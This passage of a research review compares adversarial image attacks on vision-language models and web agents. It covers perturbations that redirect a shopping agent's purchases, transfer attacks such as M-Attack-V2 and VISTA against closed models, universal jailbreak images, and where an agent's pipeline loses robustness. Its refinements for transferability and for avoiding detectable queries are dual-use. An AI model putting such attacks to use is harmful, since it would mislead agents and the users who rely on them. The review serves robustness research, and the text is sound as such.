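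Two of the three attacks, BIM and PGD, followed the victim model's gradients in steps of 1/255 and stopped early once the model gave a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence. The third, a "CLIP-based spectral attack", used four openly available CLIP encoders instead of the victim's weights, and pushed the photo's embeddings away from their original values. It changed the photo's discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, because this tends to help an attack transfer to other models.

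Paredes La Torre ran 630 trials for each combination of model and attack.

| Attack | LLaVA: correct purchases | LLaVA: published ASR | LLaVA: fall from clean | Qwen: correct purchases | Qwen: published ASR | Qwen: fall from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | | | 98.3% | | |
| BIM | 47.4% | 52.6% | 42.8 points | 93.5% | 6.5% | 4.8 points |
| PGD | 46.2% | 53.8% | 44.0 points | 92.3% | 7.7% | 6.0 points |
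| CLIP spectral | 33.1% | 66.9% | 57.1 points | 84.5% | 15.5% | 13.8 points |

The published attack success rates are 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agents made without any attack. Measuring the drop in correct purchases from the clean rate corrects for this, and the drop is still four to nine times as large for LLaVA as for Qwen. The experiments had no random-noise control, so some of the drop could come from ordinary damage to the photo.

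The paper defines success as the purchase of the attacker's product, but its figures count any failure to buy the right one. The appendix gives two examples from a page that offers a pair of pants, a golf bag and a $7,400 sweatshirt, whose photo was altered. LLaVA chose the sweatshirt when told to buy a sweater, but that was the closest match on the page anyway. When told to buy pants, it chose the golf bag, which earns the attacker nothing. The 66.9% therefore measures how often the attack left the user without the right product, and the attacker's product could have been bought much less often.

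The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 3.9 points either way, but they assume that all 630 trials were independent. Paredes La Torre does not report how many different photos and commands the trials covered. If a few photos recurred many times, the real uncertainty is larger.

### Architecture or a weak attack?

Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen2.5-VL is more robust than LLaVA-1.5 and suggests that architecture explains the gap. But LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL from 2025, and they have different encoders, language models, training data and ways of handling image size. Comparing only two models cannot show which of these differences explain the gap, even if the attacks were equally good on both.

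PGD probably did not find the strongest attacks on Qwen. The spectral attack did about twice as well, although it used nothing from Qwen and PGD had access to all of Qwen's weights. This is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. Anyone with the weights could also have used the spectral attack's images, so the white-box worst case in this shop is at least 15.5%, and PGD's 7.7% is mostly the result of a poor search.

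The spectral attack was also a grey-box attack on LLaVA-1.5 but a transfer attack on Qwen2.5-VL. Paredes La Torre computed the images on four encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14, which LLaVA uses. Qwen has its own encoder. This difference could explain much of the gap between 66.9% and 15.5%, but it can't explain the gap for BIM and PGD, which used each model's own gradients.

Paredes La Torre's attack may have used too few steps. At 1/255 per step, BIM needs at least 16 steps to use the full budget, and Paredes La Torre does not state how many it took. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) found that an attack on LLaVA kept improving noticeably until about 800 steps. Early stopping may also have weakened the attack, because an image that only just fools the model can easily stop working if the browser then rescales it.

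The gradients themselves are another possible cause. The standard image-processing code for Qwen2.5-VL blocks gradients, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, replaced it with a differentiable version before attacking the model. Paredes La Torre mentions converting images to a differentiable form but gives no details for Qwen. The printed formula for BIM and PGD subtracts the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, which would make that answer more likely. The appendix describes a loss on the attacker's chosen action, so this is probably a notation error, but confirming that would require checking the published code.

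Image size could produce a real difference between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL that has little to do with adversarial robustness. LLaVA shrinks its input to 336 by 336 pixels, while Qwen can take a screenshot at close to its original size. If Qwen could read the product names on the page and LLaVA could not, Qwen would depend less on the photos. A test with the names removed would show whether this matters.

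Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is not robust in general. They used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to raise the probability of a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy fell from 42.0% to 8.7% on the benchmark V*, from 72.7% to 10.9% on MMVP and from 56.0% to 18.3% on MMStar. Random changes also lowered accuracy considerably, to 29%, 54% and 30%, but the gradient attack lowered it further on all three. Chen and colleagues could alter the whole image, and a single token decided the answer, so their task was easier than redirecting a purchase through one photo. Even so, the model lost most of its correct answers at a quarter of the budget used in the shop, so a general resistance to gradient attacks can't explain its good result there.

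LLaVA may still be the weaker of the two families. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a third model, ALBEF, to compute altered image-text pairs, then asked other VLMs whether each image matched its text. Depending on the method, the attacks succeeded on 90% to 94% of pairs with LLaVA-Mistral-7B and on 51% to 71% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA was again more vulnerable, as in the shop experiment, but the gap was much smaller. The shop experiment is therefore decent evidence that LLaVA-1.5 makes a poor shopping agent where sellers can alter photos, but weak evidence that Qwen makes a safe one, and almost no evidence about the effect of architecture.

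### Attacking the encoder and watching the output

Zini and colleagues aimed each attack at the model's own encoder, a direct way to make the attacks equally relevant to every model. They drew 1,000 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The targets were random, so an attack could have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. A judge model, Granite-4.0-micro, compared one-sentence descriptions.

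At a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the untargeted attack succeeded on 93.7% of images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and on 99.8% with both Granite-Vision and FastVLM. These figures need a control, because a judge may call two descriptions different when the model has only mentioned another detail. Zini and colleagues do not report how often that happened with unaltered images or random noise.

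Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 increased the targeted attack's success by 16 percentage points on Qwen, but by only 3 on FastVLM and 5 on Granite-Vision. The small gains may be due to the update rule. Zini and colleagues name iterative FGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient, but their pseudocode multiplies the step size by the gradient itself. If the program did the same, small gradients could have left the images far inside the budget after 50 steps, and a larger budget would then have made no difference. This could also explain why the targeted attack failed on Phi-3.5-Vision.

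Zini and colleagues also tried to attack Qwen through the whole model. That attack failed after more than 20 minutes on an Nvidia H100 processor, while the encoder attack took about 100 seconds. A tester who tried only the whole-model attack could conclude that the model was robust when the search was just difficult.

Changing an image's embedding is easier than changing the model's answer. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 200 photos as "A coconut." With a perturbation budget of 16/255, they ran two stages of 500 steps, first against the encoder and then against the whole model. For 38 photos (19%), the encoder attack converged and the word "coconut" appeared in the model's own output. The encoder's representation moved toward the target by broadly similar amounts whether or not the attack worked. Arokiaraj and colleagues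 conclude that the language model determines the outcome by amplifying the false signal for some images and suppressing it for others.

This would explain Qwen's resistance by its architecture, but one of the measurements behind the explanation looks wrong. Arokiaraj and colleagues report that, once the model had produced "A", the token for "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among possible next tokens for every image, altered or not, so the measurement may not have used the image at all. The rank also conflicts with their statement that the training loss for the caption fell to nearly zero. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, so its loss is at least 8.2, and the average loss over the caption's three tokens is at least 2.7. The architectural explanation partly depends on this measurement, though the count of 38 captions does not.

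*Mind the Spike* (2026) found the same kind of gap in newer and larger Qwen models. Its attack tried to switch unusually large internal values on or off. At a budget of 1/255, it succeeded in at least 90% of attempts on models such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But accuracy on open-ended questions fell only from 73.9% to 70.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 72.6% to 70.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Counting internal disturbances as successful attacks would have made both models look almost defenceless.

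### A comparison that reverses the order

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a LLaVA model and Gemma 3, and found that Qwen was affected most. They asked each model "What is shown in the image?" and scored how closely its description of the altered image matched its description of the original, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack. Their measures included ROUGE-L, which is based on words that appear in the same order in both texts, and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words in context.

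The largest budget Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used was 0.005, less than a tenth of the one in the simulated shop. At that budget, an attack that only lowered the likelihood of the expected answer reduced ROUGE-L to 0.22 on Qwen, 0.26 on Gemma and 0.33 on LLaVA. The attack they designed themselves reduced it to 0.01 on Qwen, 0.22 on Gemma and 0.24 on LLaVA. Qwen scored lowest under both attacks, so the new attack alone does not explain the reversal.

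The result does not directly contradict the shop experiment. The LLaVA model is named "LLaVA-1.5" in the paper, but the citation is to LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a much later model, so the two studies may have tested different models. The measures also count changes in wording or content even when the new description is correct, and a shopping agent can describe a sweatshirt quite differently and still buy the right one.

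Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute Qwen's weakness to its having the highest proportion of layers that nearly erase their input in some directions. Their attack exploits those directions. But in their own table, by one threshold, 24.9% of the layers they examined in Qwen had a nearly erased direction, compared with 27.7% in LLaVA and 12.2% in Gemma. The proportion may help explain why their attack gained so little on Gemma, but it doesn't explain why Qwen was more vulnerable than LLaVA.

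### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

In a third comparison, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, an open VLM from Meta. They ran untargeted PGD on 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photos. They used six budgets, from 2/255 to the full range of 255/255, and between 5 and 30 steps. The table gives each model's accuracy at five of the budgets and the share of its correct answers it lost.

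| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Share lost | Llama accuracy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | | 42.8% | |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

(The clean accuracy for Llama was 41.6% in the run at 255/255.)

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by at most 10.4 percentage points, while LLaVA's fell by up to 36. But Llama had far fewer correct answers to lose. At the table's budgets up to 16/255, where a person might overlook the perturbation, Llama lost a larger share of its correct answers than LLaVA did. The ranking therefore depends on whether the tester measures the drop in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy.

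Neither version is safe to rely on, because Llama's clean accuracy in this test was 42.8%, compared with the 75.2% Meta had reported. Fox and colleagues think the prompt format, image processing or generation settings probably caused the gap. They argue that the comparison is still valid because it uses relative changes, but a fault in the image processing could also weaken the attack.

The attack looks weak. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole photo, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, since many VQA questions have only two plausible answers, but a good attack should push a model below the level of guessing. The damage to Llama also did not grow steadily with the budget. The attack probably ran for too few steps, at thirty. The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained a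 reference answer or was contained in one, so "I do not know" would match the reference answer "no".

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Results for Qwen2.5-VL alone show how much the design of a test matters.

| Study | Size | Budget | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paredes La Torre | 7B | 16/255 | Failure to buy the right product | 6.5% to 15.5% |
| Arokiaraj and colleagues | 7B | 16/255 | A chosen word in the caption | 19% |
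| Zini and colleagues | 3B | about 13/255 | A description with a different meaning | 93.7% |
| Zini and colleagues | 3B | about 13/255 | A description of a chosen other image | 9.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | 4/255 | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (V*) | 42.0% to 8.7% |
| Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues | 7B | about 1.3/255 | Overlap with the original description | ROUGE-L of 0.01 |

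These numbers can't be converted into one another. A caption can overlap little with the original and still be true, and a wrong answer may be useless to the attacker.

The same altered images can defeat a VLM's image encoder but have little effect on the VLM's answers. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attacked the encoder of a LLaVA model with CW, a method that looks for the smallest effective change. In the stronger of two settings, the encoder's accuracy at recognising images fell from 89.2% to 0.04%, while the VLM's accuracy on VQA v2 fell only from 78.4% to 75.2%. The paper's explanation is that the questions often concerned something other than what the attack had disguised. PGD reduced accuracy on the questions much further, to 51.2%, although it harmed the encoder slightly less than CW did. Ranking the two attacks by their effect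 on the encoder would therefore give the wrong order for their effect on the answers.

Tests that require a particular sentence are stricter and often use far more computation. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attacked LLaVA models with six target strings and ten images per string, using 5,000 steps of Auto-PGD on each image, and had people judge the outputs. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, only the model with an ordinary CLIP encoder failed. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed an optimiser to control a VLM's output token by token. A low success rate from an older targeted attack may therefore soon be out of date.

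The same problem affects research on harmful text. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harmfulness to identical model outputs and found that the choice of method could change the success rate. In one comparison, it also changed which model looked more robust. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions about relative safety from success rates that measure different things. For image attacks, a fair comparison would need at least the same images, task, budget and success rule, and an attack that has stopped improving on every model. None of the comparisons above shows that the attack had stopped improving on every model.

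### What a white-box rate says about use

For models with published weights, white-box attack success rates are the closest to what would occur in actual use. The computation required is unlikely to deter attackers, since the encoder attack by Zini and colleagues takes under two minutes per image on a single processor.

Most of these experiments also give the attacker advantages besides access to the weights. The attacker can usually change the whole picture, knows the question in advance and needs to fool the model only once. According to a post on NVIDIA's developer blog, real attackers rarely control every pixel, although they may be able to alter part of an object quite visibly. A whole-image test therefore overstates what a merchant can do with one photo, but it may understate what someone else could do with a large printed patch.

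Whether an attack works also depends on the user's task. An attack that makes a model describe a coffee machine as a toaster may not affect a choice that depends on price. Qian and Kang's photos, which were optimised for the choice itself, worked even though the prices were visible. A developer who tests only captions and general questions won't learn how the model handles an attacker who knows what its users will ask for.

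White-box attack success rates are most useful for comparing versions of the same model. Keeping the images, commands, attack and success rule fixed removes most of the differences that make results from separate papers hard to compare. A higher rate after an update is then good evidence that the model has become easier to attack, but a lower rate may only mean that the update has masked the gradients.

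## Transfer experiments: attacks computed on open models and tried on closed ones

Attackers who lack a closed model's weights usually compute the attack on open models and then try it on the closed one. The best attacks of 2026 make even the most resistant closed models tested describe a different picture for more than half of the images. The evidence that transferred attacks can make closed models write harmful text is much weaker, and the main studies disagree.

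### Why an image made for one model can fool another

Vision encoders from different developers learn similar tasks from similar images. To be useful for captioning, an encoder has to give photos of trains embeddings that are close to each other and far from those of butterflies. A change to a butterfly photo that moves its embedding toward those of trains in one encoder therefore has a fair chance of doing the same in another. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a monoculture risk, because so many systems rely on similar visual representations.

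But the gradient also reflects quirks of the particular surrogate, such as the grid it uses to cut the image into patches, so part of the perturbation budget goes to changes that have little effect on another model.

Attackers improve transfer by making the image depend less on the quirks of any one surrogate model. They can compute the image on several surrogates at once, because a change that works on all of them is less likely to rely on one model's quirks. They can also match parts of the photo to parts of the target picture, instead of matching the two as wholes. At every step, M-Attack (2025) takes a random crop of each and makes the crops' embeddings more alike, which favours changes that resemble the target's details.

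Its successor, M-Attack-V2, also averages the noisy gradients that different crops give. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* treats each gradient as the sum of a part that all crops share and a part peculiar to one crop. The shared part survives averaging, while the peculiar parts mostly cancel. If a single crop's gradient has variance σ², the average over K crops has a variance of at most

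σ²/K + ρσ² · (K − 1)/K

where ρ is the average correlation between the peculiar parts. With 20 crops and a correlation of 0.1, at most 14.5% of the variance remains. No number of crops can bring this bound below 10%, so averaging helps less when the crops share the same errors. In practice, M-Attack-V2 raised the similarity between successive gradients from almost 0 to about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means that they point the same way.

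The choice of surrogates can matter as much as the method. One experiment ran M-Attack-V2 with four different pairs of surrogates. On GPT-4o, success ranged from 79% to 96%. On Claude 3.7, it was 70% with the pair that had worked worst on GPT-4o and at most 16% with the other three. A tester who had tried only one of those three would have judged Claude 3.7 to be nearly immune.

### M-Attack-V2 on six closed models

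The main test of M-Attack-V2 used 100 pairs of images. In each pair, the researchers altered one image, within a budget of 16/255, so that a model would describe the other. They sent the altered images to six commercial models through the developers' public interfaces. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the six models, judged each description against the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 or more counted as a success.

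| Closed model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Adding two surrogates that differed in kind from the original set raised the attack success rate on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. The 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra therefore depends on the attacker's choice of surrogates as well as on the model's robustness, and a better set could well raise it further.

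The researchers also ran an older attack, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2023, which matches whole images on a single encoder. It succeeded on at most 2% of images with GPT-6 Astra and at most 5% with any of the six models, so a developer who had tested only this attack would have missed the weakness.

The rates are also less precise than they appear in the table. With the same settings, the attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time in the paper's main test, 68% in a comparison of budgets and 69% in a comparison of step sizes. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 76%, 58% and 72%. The attack uses random crops and the models' answers vary between queries, which may explain the differences. A repeat with 1,000 pairs gave better estimates, all lower than the headline rates: 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna. No earlier attack exceeded 36% on any of the three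 models in that larger test.

On some models, success falls quickly as the budget shrinks. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the three GPT-6 models. At 4/255, it succeeded on 13% to 20% with those models and 57% with Grok 4.7. Larger changes are often visible. People asked to sort altered photos from originals spotted 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. An attacker whose photo has to pass a careful look would therefore need a smaller budget than the one used for the headline rates, and would succeed less often on the GPT-6 models.

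### An attack guided by a model's answers

A surrogate can also direct the attack to the wrong part of a photo, because the regions that most affect an open encoder's output may have little effect on the closed model's. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tries to correct for this. Its attack, VISTA, covers small regions of the photo in turn, questions a VLM about the result, and records where the answers change most. It then concentrates the pixel changes in those regions, still using gradients from open surrogates.

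One version of VISTA queries the closed model 121 times per image, at a cost of 15 to 21 cents. The other queries an open model and sends nothing to the closed one until the image is finished, so the closed model's developer has no preparatory queries to detect. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested both on 100 pairs of pictures, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and the same passing score of 0.3.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
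|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| VISTA, questioning an open model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questioning the closed model | 97% | 85% | 70% |

On GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the differences are too small to mean much with 100 pairs. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA's success fell from 70% to 19% without the questioning. The open model's answers were almost as useful to the attacker as Claude's own, which suggests that the two models rely on much the same parts of a picture.

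At 8/255, VISTA succeeded on only 5% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6, no better than simpler attacks. Doubling the budget to 16/255 raised its success rate to 70%, a far steeper rise than on the other two models. This jump is hard to explain, and it would be worth having another group repeat the experiment before relying on the 70% figure.

Closed models were not generally harder to attack than open ones. M-Attack succeeded on 96% of images against GPT-5, but on 53% against the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VISTA reached 72% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by questioning a different open model. Arokiaraj and colleagues reached only 19% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the same budget, even with full access to its weights. However, they required a particular word in the caption, while VISTA only needed a description roughly like the target's.

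### How close a description has to be

These rates depend heavily on the passing score of 0.3. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised it to 0.5, VISTA's success rate fell from 97% to 69% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 0.8, the rates were 28% and 7%.

Three annotators, who did not know the judge's decisions, read 300 answers to VISTA images and found that 77.7% matched the target. The judge had passed 79.3% at the lenient limit of 0.3, and it agreed with the annotators on 93.7% of the answers. This limit is therefore reasonable for deciding whether an answer broadly describes the target picture, but it is a poor measure of how well the attacker controls the details.

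Keywords are a better test of detail. For the M-Attack experiments, people wrote a few keywords for each target picture, and a judge model counted how many matched the description. The next table compares the measures. The first column of results is for the 2023 attack by Zhao and colleagues. That attack hardly works on GPT-6 Astra, so its results show how often each measure records a success by chance.

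| Measure of success | 2023 attack, GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the keywords | 13% to 14% | 69% | 99% |
| At least half of the keywords | 3% to 7% | 50% | 88% |
| All of the keywords | 0% | 20% | 48% |
| Judge's score of 0.3 or more | 0% to 2% | 60% | 97% |

The judge's low rate for the 2023 attack is reassuring because it means the judge rarely passes an unrelated description. The loosest keyword measure is less trustworthy because it requires only one match from up to four keywords per picture.

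The attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra falls from 60%, as scored by the judge, to 20% when the description has to match every keyword. The 20% probably understates the attack's success, because even a model describing the unaltered target picture would leave out some of the keywords. A tester would need to know how often that happens to interpret the 20%.

The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to hide what a photo shows needs only a broadly wrong description. A seller who wants an agent to see a particular brand and model needs those details to match, so the strict measure reflects that risk better.

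The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On GPT-5, VISTA led M-Attack by 97% to 96% according to the judge, but M-Attack led by 63% to 39% on the share of descriptions that matched at least two of three keywords. The order also reversed on Gemini 3.5 Flash, where VISTA led by 85% to 81% according to the judge and M-Attack led by 55% to 29% on keywords. VISTA led on both measures only on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

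### Newer models are not steadily harder to fool

The researchers behind M-Attack-V2 also ran it on an older generation of models, at the same budget.

| Developer | Earlier model | Success | Later model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 96% to 100% | GPT-6 Astra | 60% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | 67% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% |

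OpenAI's models became harder to fool, Google's hardly changed and Anthropic's became easier. The comparison is imperfect, because a different judge scored the earlier models and because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash belong to different product lines. The researchers also chose their surrogates by how well they worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That choice may have made the attack less suited to GPT-6, so some of OpenAI's apparent progress could disappear if an attacker chose surrogates for GPT-6, but it cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse than its predecessor.

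M-Attack's success rate changed even more between Claude versions. It succeeded on 9% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, and on 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the M-Attack-V2 test. Different teams produced the two figures, but their results for M-Attack on GPT-5 agree closely (96% in one, 93% to 98% in the other), so the change is probably real. The newer Claude version may have a new vision encoder that resembles the surrogates more closely. A good result for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the next version will resist the same attack.

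More reasoning did not protect the models much either. Success rates on GPT-5 ranged from 96% to 100% across three levels of reasoning effort, with no steady trend. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images with o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons. In some cases o3 described suspicious marks in the photo, examined them more closely and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

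### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

All the attacks above try to change what a model describes. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) instead looked for universal jailbreaks, single images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They optimized each image to raise the probability of harmful answers to a set of such requests, and tried the images on more than 40 open VLMs. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

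Every image worked on the model the researchers used to compute it, and finding one took fewer than 500 steps. An image computed on a single model had no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Images computed on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others, and finding them took about as many steps as attacking one model.

Images did transfer between closely related models. Four of the models had started from identical components and differed only in how much additional data they had learned from. An image computed on the first raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. Further training weakened the effect. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data raised the score only from about 30% to about 40% once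 the model had completed three passes. An image computed jointly on eight close relatives of a target model transferred to it almost perfectly.

One closely related model resisted every image, including those computed on eight other models. Its developers had trained the projector on its own before training it together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model. They also suggest that images give the attacker so much freedom that the search can find one that works on eight models without using anything a ninth shares with them. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has roughly 10^1,900,000 possible versions, compared with about 10^100 for a typical text attack.

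These results imply that a jailbreak image computed on an early checkpoint may fail on the finished model simply because training continued, so the developer has to compute new images on the version that will be released. Releasing closely related open models also gives outsiders better surrogates for any model in the same family that stays closed.

Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They write that other ways of optimising the images might have changed the findings, and they do not claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible.

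### Two reports of more success

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one image computed on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The attack, UltraBreak, pairs the image with a text prompt that encourages the model to comply. The image is a visible pattern containing letter-like shapes, so a person would notice it at once.

On five other open models, UltraBreak raised the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 6% to 52% on AdvBench, a standard set of such requests. On two other sets, the average rose from 41% to 71% and from 35% to 59%. On three closed models, the average rose from 20% to 32%.

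The text prompt accounts for some of this. With the prompt alone, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 91% of the AdvBench requests, so the image could add at most 9 percentage points. On the three other open models that Cui and colleagues tested with the prompt alone, compliance averaged 4%, and adding the image raised it to 46%. The image clearly transferred to those models, although two of them come from the same Qwen family as the surrogate.

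The closed-model result is harder to interpret because Cui and colleagues compare the full attack with plain requests, and the prompt could account for much of the 12-point gain. The three models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are also small and fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Multi-Faceted Attack combines an image with two kinds of adversarial text, one to get past the model's training and one to get past content filters. Yang and colleagues report that the full combination succeeded in 58.5% of cases across 17 models, and in just over half on the nine commercial ones, according to a majority vote of five people. They also tested the image alone on six open models, one of which provided the encoder used to compute it. On the other five, the image raised the average rate of harmful answers from 14.5% to 53.5%.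 The rate with the image ranged from 17.5% on Llama 3.2 Vision, up from 10% without an attack, to 85% on mPLUG-Owl2.

The image therefore transferred between open models. The commercial results do not show that it also transferred to closed ones, because the text could account for those results. When Yang and colleagues tested each component alone on the six open models, one of the text components worked slightly better than the image.

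### Changing what a model sees or what it says

The conflicting results would make sense if attacks that change what a picture appears to show transfer more easily than attacks that force a particular answer. Encoders have much in common, so if one represents a photo as a train, another may well do the same. To force a particular answer, the attacker also has to steer the language model through a projector, and projectors differ even between models built from the same parts.

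The two more successful jailbreaks fit this account, because in both cases the images that transferred contained something that other models could recognise. Yang and colleagues made the image's embedding resemble that of a written instruction, and never optimised the language model's output. Cui and colleagues optimised the output, but with constraints that pushed the image toward simple, robust shapes. Without those constraints, the image still worked well on its own surrogate, but its average success rate on the three models that resisted the prompt alone fell from 46% to 13%.

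Safety training does not seem to explain why jailbreak images transfer less well than images that make a model describe a train. Only the jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusals, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that their images failed to transfer whether or not the language model had been through safety training. They also note that Bailey and colleagues could not show transfer for images computed on two models together for a purpose other than jailbreaking.

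The studies' attacks may simply have differed in strength, which is harder to rule out. M-Attack-V2 uses crops, averaged gradients and carefully chosen surrogates, while Schaeffer and colleagues used multiple surrogates but none of the other refinements. The 2023 attack by Zhao and colleagues was also designed to change what the model sees, and it almost never worked on the GPT-6 models. Jailbreaking was a harder task too, because each image had to work for many requests, while each M-Attack image had one target and had to work for only one simple question.

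A direct test would compare attacks that try to make unseen models describe a chosen picture with attacks that try to make them output a chosen sentence, using the same photos, surrogates, budget and optimiser for both. None of these studies ran this test. The account is plausible and fits most of the results, but the evidence for it comes from experiments that differ in several ways besides the attack's goal.

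Even if that is correct, an agent can still be vulnerable, because an attacker does not have to force the words "Click [21]" if the agent will choose them itself after misreading a product photo. Qian and Kang's altered photos, computed on open surrogates, misled GPT-4o in this way.

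## Experiments on whole agents

Qian and Kang's test of GPT-4o ended when the model named a place to click. In a working agent, the software must then carry out the click, and the website or computer must respond as the attacker hoped, before a user loses money or files. Researchers who tested image attacks through these steps found success rates from 0% to about 90%. Much of the variation seems to come from how well the attacker fitted the image to the agent's software.

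### Following an attack from part to part

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, VisualWebArena-Adv, in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. The models they tested, such as GPT-4V and GPT-4o, are now outdated, but their method for finding where an agent loses robustness is still useful.

The test has 200 tasks on a classified-ads site, a discussion forum and a shop, all running in a test environment. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controls one image, such as the photo in the attacker's own listing. The perturbation budget is 16/256, and the image takes up less than 5% of the page. In some tasks the attacker wants the agent to believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. In others the attacker wants the agent to do something, such as put the item in the basket or post a comment. A hand-written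 script for each task checks the final state of the site, and sometimes the agent's answer, to determine whether the attacker succeeded.

Wu and colleagues represent each agent as a graph whose nodes are the agent's components. An arrow connects two components when one receives the other's output. Each arrow's weight is the success rate the attacker would have if everything after that point followed the received content perfectly and the attacker did nothing more.

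For example, many agents include a captioner, a smaller model that describes the page's images in words for the main model. Suppose an altered photo makes the captioner write what the attacker wants in 80% of runs, and the main model acts on such captions half the time. The arrow from the captioner has a weight of 0.8, because the attack would succeed in 80% of runs if the main model always acted on the caption. The arrow from the main model to the website has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the main model reduced the attack's success. The two rates can be multiplied only because the 50% is measured over runs in which the caption was already wrong.

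Wu and colleagues measured these weights for three agents built on GPT-4o.

| What GPT-4o receives | Captions that serve the attacker | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from an open captioner | 92% | 31% |
| Screenshot and captions that GPT-4o wrote itself | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot only | | 10% |

The attacker had the open captioner's weights and could optimise the photo directly to make the captioner output a chosen sentence. For the other two agents, the attacker had to optimise the photo on four open CLIP encoders and rely on the attack transferring. Developers add captioners to improve an agent's ordinary performance, but the open captioner tripled the attacker's success rate. It made the photo almost as effective as readable instructions planted in the listing's text, which succeeded in 40% of tasks.

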